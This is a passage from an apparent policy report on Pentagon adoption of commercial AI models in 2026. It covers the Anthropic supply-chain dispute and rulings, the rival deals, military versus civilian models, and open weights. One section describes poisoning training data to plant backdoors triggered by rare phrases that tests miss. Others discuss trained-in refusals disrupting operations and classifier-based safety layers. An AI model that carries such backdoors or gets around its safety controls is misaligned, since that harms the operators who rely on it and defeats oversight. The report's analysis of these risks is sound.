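GenAI.mil brought commercial models to the Pentagon's office work. Pentagon leaders also wanted them on the networks where officers plan operations and study intelligence. On January 12, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a new AI strategy and said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) explains that the department planned to put an "any lawful use" term in its contracts. Anthropic refused the term, and the Pentagon moved to exclude the company.

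Anthropic's rivals took its place within weeks. News of a classified Pentagon deal with xAI came out on February 23, and OpenAI signed its own on February 27. In late April, a source told Reuters that Google had signed too, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mixture of proprietary model developers, open-source ones and infrastructure companies. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had yet to release a model to the public, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out when she asked why the Pentagon had chosen it.

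The deals were less complete than the announcement implied. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still finalising details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be available. By September, soldiers using Maven had newer versions of ChatGPT and had tried Grok, but Mazol still described extending frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as something the department was "going to" do.

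After the May announcement, several outlets reported that the Pentagon had cut the time it takes to approve AI for classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three. PYMNTS, relaying Reuters, attributes this to "industry participants", who have a stake in the matter but should know how long approval took. The Pentagon's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no such figure. The Pentagon also wrote there that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but this refers to their work with GenAI.mil, not to network approval.

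ChatGPT's rollout makes the three-month figure harder to accept as a general rule. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon be on GenAI.mil, but it arrived almost nine months later, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls "months of security testing". That was for unclassified work, which should be easier. Contract talks or engineering may explain some of the delay, and a company could have moved faster on a classified network under a separate process. The figure may be true of some companies, but it isn't official.

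### Reasons and objections

The Pentagon buys commercial AI mainly because the companies make the best models. CDAO called its policy "commercial-first" and said the 2025 awards would help the US keep its advantage over its adversaries. Pentagon officials signed so many companies at once to avoid depending on any one of them. They also see slowing AI development as dangerous. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer, asked about calls to slow down, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

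The companies talk more about service than about war. OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted to help government employees "cut down on the red tape and paperwork". Anthropic described its award as part of a commitment to US national security that began more than a year earlier. These are public relations statements, though they fit what most military users seem to do with the products.

In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other technology workers urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same position, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The workers objected to particular uses, and Anthropic itself wanted to keep supplying the military. Their objections had little visible effect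 on the contracts. OpenAI signed its classified agreement anyway, and Amazon and Microsoft were on the list in May.

Outside critics have complained mostly about secrecy and the companies' current influence on military policy. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Business of Military AI* criticises the industry's growing role in deciding how the military buys, tests and oversees products the industry profits from. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who read the released contracts for Biddle, said engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also doubted the companies' published limits, since they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" before they began talking about red lines.

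In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and complained that the only evidence of success the Pentagon had offered was the number of people using its tools. The papers released to Biddle in September answer part of her request, but they are heavily redacted. The government blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment.

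### What would each side lose?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune relayed in December. The agreement's $200 million ceiling is 0.4 percent of that, or about 0.2 percent a year if the full amount is paid over the two-year term. The $2 million on the public record equals 21 minutes of revenue at that rate. In June 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was a fifth as large, the same ceiling equalled 2 percent of it.

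Anthropic's position was similar. When the Pentagon cancelled its contract, which had a $200 million ceiling, the company was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, according to Fortune (2026). The ceiling was about 1 percent of that revenue.

OpenAI has not been charging the government much, either. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025), the agency that negotiates government-wide purchases. At that price, OpenAI presumably wants something other than immediate revenue, such as future contracts, influence or goodwill. The government can also hurt a developer in ways that these percentages don't measure. According to Fortune, the lost contract was a smaller worry for Anthropic than the chance that the supply-chain risk designation would force other businesses to stop using Claude.

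The sums are small for the Pentagon as well. The four agreements from 2025 would cost at most $800 million in total. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) puts the defence budget request for 2026 at $961.6 billion, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems. The maximum cost of the agreements is less than 0.1 percent of the full request and about 2.4 percent of the $33.7 billion.

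The Pentagon's dependence on the developers has little to do with what it pays them. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing it would mean. Staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. US Central Command reportedly used it to help identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth had banned it. The National Security Agency was also reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the ban.

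On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also claimed that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He had an incentive to say so in the middle of a lawsuit against Anthropic. Even so, the military seems to have changed its main supplier of classified AI in about seven months, which is quick for an organisation of its size.

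That was possible because OpenAI and xAI had models of roughly the same quality to sell. The Pentagon can do without one frontier developer, but it would be in a much worse position if all of them stopped. Michael argued for having several suppliers because any one of them might fall behind the frontier and leave soldiers with a worse model, but having several doesn't help if a law stops every company at the same point. The Pentagon's experience of building its own models comes mostly from the homebrew systems that its 80,000 early users had, and it is already short of computing power for the models it buys. "We don't have the capacity," its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September, referring to inference rather than to training a new frontier model.

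## Who decides what a commercial model may do in military hands?

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the two could not agree on who sets the limits for a model that soldiers use. Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions in its terms. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, whatever the company's own policy said. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

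### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave commercial customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

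For a long time the Pentagon does not seem to have minded Anthropic's two prohibitions. After 18 months of vetting, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force. The dispute started in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, then made the demand a rule for every AI contract.

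Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because, it argued, the model was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It prohibited surveillance on the grounds that AI had changed what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could turn them into a profile of every person mentioned. Better models would weaken the objection about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance.

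The Pentagon worried that a company would have a say in military operations. Emil Michael described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it. Still, an officer planning a raid would understandably not want to depend on calling Anthropic for an exception.

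### From ultimatum to designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because a designation treats a company as a danger to national security, while the act would have treated Anthropic as essential.

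Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred even an army base's caterer from using Claude for routine office work.

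The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael finishing a four-page risk memo on March 2 and Hegseth signing the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The California case involved the older law, which addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), involved a 2018 supply-chain statute, in which Congress instead wrote "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". A judge could therefore find, without contradiction, that the newer law covered Anthropic and the older one did not.

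In California, Lin suspended all the government's measures against Anthropic on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on August 27. Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No evidence supported the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, and government lawyers stopped defending it.

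The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government raised the same concern in California but conceded there that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

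On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority left the president and the defence secretary to weigh that danger against the dangers of using AI with fewer limits.

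Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop hostile actors such as foreign spies. Katsas read the law more broadly. In his reading, to "manipulate" a product could mean to control it skilfully, with no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". That quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court.

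The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with what government lawyers told Lin. They said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, which Lin took as an admission that signing would not have spared the company. But the courts were also judging different acts, since Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts together with the formal designation, while the Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law.

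Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Henderson wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own account of the law supported the opposite reading. The dissent seems stronger on what Congress intended, but Katsas has a point about the wording, since "any person" is an odd phrase to choose for foreign spies alone.

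### What has happened since

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

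Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands. MeriTalk reported in April that it stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, which is far narrower than Hegseth's original post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers in the California case said contractors could still use Claude for other federal work or for commercial customers. They also said the designation under the older law would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system.

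### Where a limit can sit

The judges disagreed partly because "restrictions on Claude" can mean several things. Some restrictions are only terms that customers agree to, such as a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a developer's product. Others change how the model behaves. The table shows how each kind of limit worked on Claude Gov, based on the Northern District of California's findings.

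| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How it worked on Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The two parties, by agreement | The Pentagon wanted any lawful use, and Anthropic refused |
| Usage policy | The developer, unless a contract overrides it | It had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy |
| Training | Anyone who has the weights and the means and permission to retrain them | Anthropic trained each model, and the Pentagon tested it before use |
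| Monitoring software | Whoever controls the software around the model | It recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and it could not block a request |
| Hosting | Whoever runs the computers | Anthropic could not see requests, change the model or shut it down |

The two prohibitions that caused the dispute were purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and probably would not have known about it.

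Katsas was worried about the limits that developers train into a model. These work without anyone at the company watching, and they can stop users whom the company never meant to stop. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. A refusal like that could be much worse in a battle than in an office.

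Even if Anthropic accepted any lawful use, its model could still refuse a use that the contract permits, because changing the contract does not change the model's weights. The Pentagon protects itself against unwanted refusals by testing each model before deploying it. Anthropic can't quietly update a model once it is deployed. It has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. Testers can't try every request, so some risk of an unexpected refusal remains, as it does with models from OpenAI, Google and every other developer.

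LawAI, a legal research institute, considers whether the Defense Production Act would allow the government to order a company to retrain its model. The answer depends partly on whether the act covers products that a company doesn't already make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, say it does, but Congress did not clearly write this into the act. The Pentagon never carried out its threat, so no court had to decide.

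### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI reached its classified agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth's January memo required all such contracts to allow any lawful use, yet OpenAI says it restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, much as Anthropic tried to.

Both could be true. OpenAI's restrictions might cover only what is already illegal, in which case they would add little to the any-lawful-use term. Or they might be technical, so that the Pentagon has permission to attempt any lawful use but the software blocks some of them. There is some evidence for a technical safeguard. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater".

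Amodei was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic, and OpenAI claimed that its deal was safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government. Outsiders cannot check who was right while the contract's oversight section remains redacted. Strong technical limits would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish for a model that rarely refuses.

Even less is known about the terms that Google, SpaceX and the other suppliers accepted in May. If Hegseth was right that other companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if officials followed the January memo, these companies have probably left the limits on military use of their models to the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

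There is a serious case for leaving limits to the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the Washington case, compared with 15 for Anthropic. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not a company's chief executive. The argument's weakness is that it relies on the law being up to date, and Anthropic doubted that surveillance law was.

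### A request to stop research

The Anthropic dispute was about the use of finished models. In early December 2026, the government reportedly tried to influence research as well. According to a New York Times report relayed by Digg (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*), the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, and to restrict any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

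The companies themselves had told the government about the weaknesses they found, and they say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. On December 5 they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

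Calling this a refusal would be too strong, because restricting access to the findings partly meets what the agency reportedly wanted, and the companies may have agreed to more in private. The agency also has mixed interests, since it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. A weakness that only a few people know about is more useful for breaking codes than one that everybody has fixed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

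The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had spent most of the year removing Anthropic from its systems. The department evidently remained interested in what Anthropic's researchers were doing even after it excluded the company as a supplier.

### How independent is a private developer?

The dispute is some evidence that private status gives an AI company little independence. Anthropic refused two uses out of a great many, and the government responded with measures that went far beyond cancelling a contract. More than a hundred business customers told the company of their fears or doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Law360's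 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other US companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Anthropic refused, sued and remained in business. A court blocked the government's measures 17 days after the company filed its case. By April, officials were discussing Mythos with the company, even though the president had declared that the government would never deal with it again. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reports that investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19. A court in Washington had ruled against Anthropic almost two months earlier, so investors knew about the ruling when they bought the shares.

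Anthropic's survival is limited evidence that other companies could resist government pressure, though. When government lawyers pointed to its growing revenue in the spring, Lin gave the figures little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company. Anthropic also had a very popular product and could afford years of litigation. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would have far more reason to give in and, under the Washington ruling, less hope of winning in court.

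The separation between company and state looks real but limited. Anthropic could decide what it would sell, and no one forced it to change Claude, but it could not control what the military would do with AI because the Pentagon had other suppliers. A company's red lines apply only to its own models, so limiting military AI in general would take a law or a treaty that binds every supplier or the Pentagon itself.

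## Do militaries use the same models, chips and data centers as everyone else?

Mostly they do, at least until the late stages of a model's development and deployment. The Pentagon's models are trained on the same kinds of chips as the public's and, as far as outsiders can tell, in the same training runs. They begin to differ when a company adjusts a model for government customers, and they are most clearly separate once the model is installed on a network the public can't reach. The table shows each stage from chip manufacturing to military use.

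| Step | Military and civilian versions | Possible sign of a military version |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Same products | None on the chip, only the buyer's name |
| Data center | Same equipment, sometimes in separate buildings | Approval for secret data, cleared staff, no internet connection |
| Pre-training | Apparently shared | A military contract or secret training data |
| Post-training | Sometimes separate | Different weights, fewer refusals |
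| Hosting | Separate for classified work | The network |
| Use | Overlapping, since much military work is office work | The user and the content of the request |

### Chips and pre-training

The chips that train frontier models have no separate military version. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and argue that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software at all, so restrictions on the parts would also affect ordinary computing. That is a bit too strong for hardware. A customs officer can tell an H100 from a laptop processor, and a rule can apply to one without the other, although the officer can't tell which H100s are going to an army.

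In 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, the same chips sold to commercial customers. Outsiders know about the request only because the PLA published it. US export rules, which try to keep such chips from military users in China, therefore depend heavily on information about the buyer.

Pre-training is just as hard to identify as military or civilian from outside. A model meant for office work and one meant for battle planning can learn from the same text and code, so the cluster would draw similar power and run similar programs for either. An inspector would need to see the contract or the training data, and might still find that the model was meant for both.

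The Claude models used by Anthropic's commercial customers and by the intelligence agencies probably came from the same pre-training run. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the Claude on classified networks as a "custom fine-tuned version". Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, so Anthropic evidently started with a model it already had.

### The buildings

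Much classified AI work takes place in data centers that cloud companies run. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all offer data centers that the US government has approved for secret or top secret information. These contain much the same servers as commercial data centers but have no connection to the public internet, and their staff need security clearances. A chip in a classified data center can't also serve the public, but the company can buy identical chips for its other data centers, and the same engineers may design both kinds of data center.

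Some commercial data centers may soon stand on military land. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered companies leases on spare land at five bases, where they could build AI data centers at their own expense. These data centers could serve ordinary commercial customers, so their location would be poor evidence of their use. In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January, the Department of War (2026) promised to draw on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI. It also planned to help set technical standards for new secure data centers.

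The US nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, also use commercial models. In July 2025, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff for research on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. Earlier that year, OpenAI had agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A physicist could use the same model to work on both warheads and batteries, but a rule that sorted AI by building would have to treat the whole laboratory as either military or civilian.

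### What is different about a government version?

According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude Gov refuses less often than its other models when working with classified material, and is better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security. The announcement contains no test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvements are. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top secret environments.

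Refusing fewer requests than the commercial version is a weak but usable sign that a model is a military version. A tester with access to both could give each the same thousand requests and count the refusals. The sign is weak because anyone who has a model's weights, including hobbyists and criminals, can train it to refuse less.

OpenAI's unclassified version, ChatGPT Mil, seems closer to the public product. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon advertised it as "a familiar commercial experience". It started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for particular jobs, and other features were to follow. One suggested use was filling in travel forms.

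OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for the classified service, which runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls. The software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and prohibited ones, and OpenAI can update them. The company also says it won't supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices (computers at the point of use, such as one aboard a drone).

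OpenAI argues that its models therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link but less convincing for weapons that stay connected, since a model in a distant data center could still choose their targets. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its contract and the staff it plans to keep involved.

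The arrangement also gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had. Once Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov, it could not see requests or change anything. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the company's limits, which requires some view of what the model is doing. Whoever runs the safety software could presumably also interrupt a user's work. Three days after the Pentagon reached this agreement, Michael's risk memo treated much the same control as a danger in Anthropic's case, although Anthropic didn't have it.

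Google reportedly gave the Pentagon more control by agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. A research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, publicly described the same term and called the deal "shameful", according to Fortune (2026). If the settings are only filters around the model, Google could change them and still use the same weights as the public Gemini.

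Google also sells an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to Google and can run Gemini on a customer's own premises. A developer can't monitor requests there, so any limits on use have to be in the model, the software delivered with it or the contract.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that the model may be one of the less specifically military parts of a military AI system. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that it was "simple to swap out the models". According to the magazine, the hard part is rewiring everything people have built around them. Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told the magazine that the military was using Claude more like a chatbot than like an agent that works on its own. In his strategy, Hegseth asks for systems with replaceable parts so that the Pentagon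 can change models as quickly as companies release them.

Military models would differ more from commercial ones if the Pentagon carried out its plan to let companies train copies on classified data. The Decoder notes that before this plan, models could read such data but could not be trained on it. Reading a secret report doesn't change a model's weights, but training on it could leave traces of the report in them, so the weights would presumably become classified and the company could not reuse them in a commercial product.

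This would also create a problem inside the Pentagon. Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, is concerned about using one such model across the whole department. Its staff don't all have permission to see the same secrets, and a model trained on secret information might reveal it to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The department might need several versions, each with its own training data and users.

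### Does the Pentagon require new models within 30 days?

Militaries do not use quite the same models, chips and data centers as everyone else, but the Pentagon wants quick access to newly released models. In his military AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. These terms do not commit the Pentagon to installing every new model within 30 days, although GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the latest frontier models must reach soldiers by then.

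In practice it has sometimes taken much longer. The Pentagon added Gemini 3.0 Flash to GenAI.mil in late April 2026, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). Google had released that model to the public in December, more than four months earlier. ChatGPT also missed its planned launch date on the platform, which *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had reported in June.

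Military users can also get access to a model before the public does. When Breaking Defense reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic had not yet released the model to the public.

The 30-day target leaves no time to build a separate military model after the commercial one comes out, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months. To get the newest model that quickly, the Pentagon has to use the company's pre-trained weights and limit itself to testing and fairly small changes. The target also gives developers a reason to start preparing the military version before they release the commercial one.

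### Open weights

With a closed model, an army needs the developer or a cloud company to give it access. With open weights, it can help itself.

A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the model. An army can copy it to computers with no outside connection, retrain it on its own data and use it without sending requests to the developer, which may never know. The developer can forbid military use in the licence, but it can only object to violations it discovers, and a foreign army is hard to sue.

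Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta prohibited military use of Llama and said the researchers had no permission, but it had no way to take the model back. The project became public only because the researchers described it in a paper. ChatBIT shows how easily an army can copy a model, but it was not a frontier system because it was built on a small, older version of Llama.

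Days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. This mattered to American contractors, who generally have to respect licences, but didn't change what the PLA could do. The PLA also buys systems based on DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers are in China. As with Llama, any other army can download these models too.

The Pentagon is also interested in open-source suppliers, which Emil Michael described in May as "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. The attraction is understandable after the dispute with Anthropic, because a supplier can't take back model weights that the Pentagon already has, though China can get the same weights if they are public.

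Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that keeping weights secret would help much, because attackers can recover training data, and even some of a model's parameters, by sending it requests. But such attacks usually produce only fragments or an imitation, so a closed model is still considerably harder for a foreign army to copy than one it can download in full.

### Should militaries have separate models?

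*Mind the Gap* mainly argues for separation. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, and Whittaker is at the messaging service Signal. They think the debate over military AI has focused too much on whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They are more concerned about surveillance and targeting, for which armies already use AI.

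Part of their case is about personal data. Companies train commercial models on vast amounts of internet material, including information about people's identities and activities. An army can use such a model to help watch or target people, and so can its enemies if they can buy or download it. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that no known method reliably stops a model from exposing personal data it has learned. They cite Lavender and other systems that the Israeli army used to pick targets in Gaza. As they acknowledge, those were not general-purpose models, so the example is better evidence of the harm from bad targeting data than of any danger specific to commercial chatbots.

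They also argue that commercial models make the army itself easier to attack. Someone could plant poisoned text on websites that developers later collect for training, to teach a model to misbehave in certain situations. A worker who rates a model's answers during post-training could also sabotage it. Safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of where every part came from and who worked on it. Developers can't provide that for billions of web pages. A Navy official quoted in *Mind the Gap* said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

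The Pentagon tests models before using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it gives each new Claude model requests that resemble real work and compares the answers with earlier results and with human ones. These tests should catch common mistakes, but they are less likely to catch sabotage triggered only by a rare phrase, because testers would have to guess the phrase.

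Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models. They want governments to find out whether armed forces could develop models without building on commercial ones, and whether those models would be more accurate. They don't claim that separation would solve every problem. A military-only model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could see its answers might still extract secret data from it.

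The obvious objection to a separate military model is that it would cost more and perform worse. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". According to GovCIO Media, Michael told reporters that he wanted the Pentagon to use the full abilities of models that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on. Hegseth also wrote, without giving evidence, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that don't behave as intended.

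Cost is the weaker of the two objections. Thirty thousand H100s would cost less than 3 percent of the 2026 defence request for science, technology and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could pay for the chips, although a data center, staff and failed experiments would add a lot to the bill. Keeping up with the companies would be harder, because the Pentagon would have to hire researchers they also want and then train a new model every few months. Otherwise, soldiers would soon have a worse model than the public has.

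Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a model built for one military task can be better at it than a general-purpose one. A program that only detects ships in satellite images doesn't need a general-purpose model's other abilities, and its developers can know much more about its training data. Keeping military and commercial models separate seems practical for tools like that. For drafting reports, writing software or working in dozens of languages, it would probably mean accepting a weaker model.

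Separation would also create a military program able to advance the frontier without the companies. No such program is publicly known to exist now, and one could continue even if commercial training were banned.

### Does any military train its own frontier model?

There is no public evidence that the American or Chinese military has pre-trained a frontier model of its own. In the publicly known cases, militaries have bought, downloaded and adapted models that companies made. Known US plans for training on classified data also start with copies of commercial models.

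The US government owns machines that could train a frontier model. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer used for nuclear weapons research, has more than 40,000 AI-capable chips, each very roughly equal to an H100. In theory, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. But it is needed for other work, and the laboratory would also need the training data and people who know how to manage such a run, most of whom work for companies.

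A classified program could leave little public record, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule one out. The lack of evidence is more reassuring about the United States, where contracts, lawsuits and leaks have revealed a good deal about military AI, than about China, which has removed even its unclassified requests from the internet.

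## Has US law managed to tell military from civilian AI users in China?

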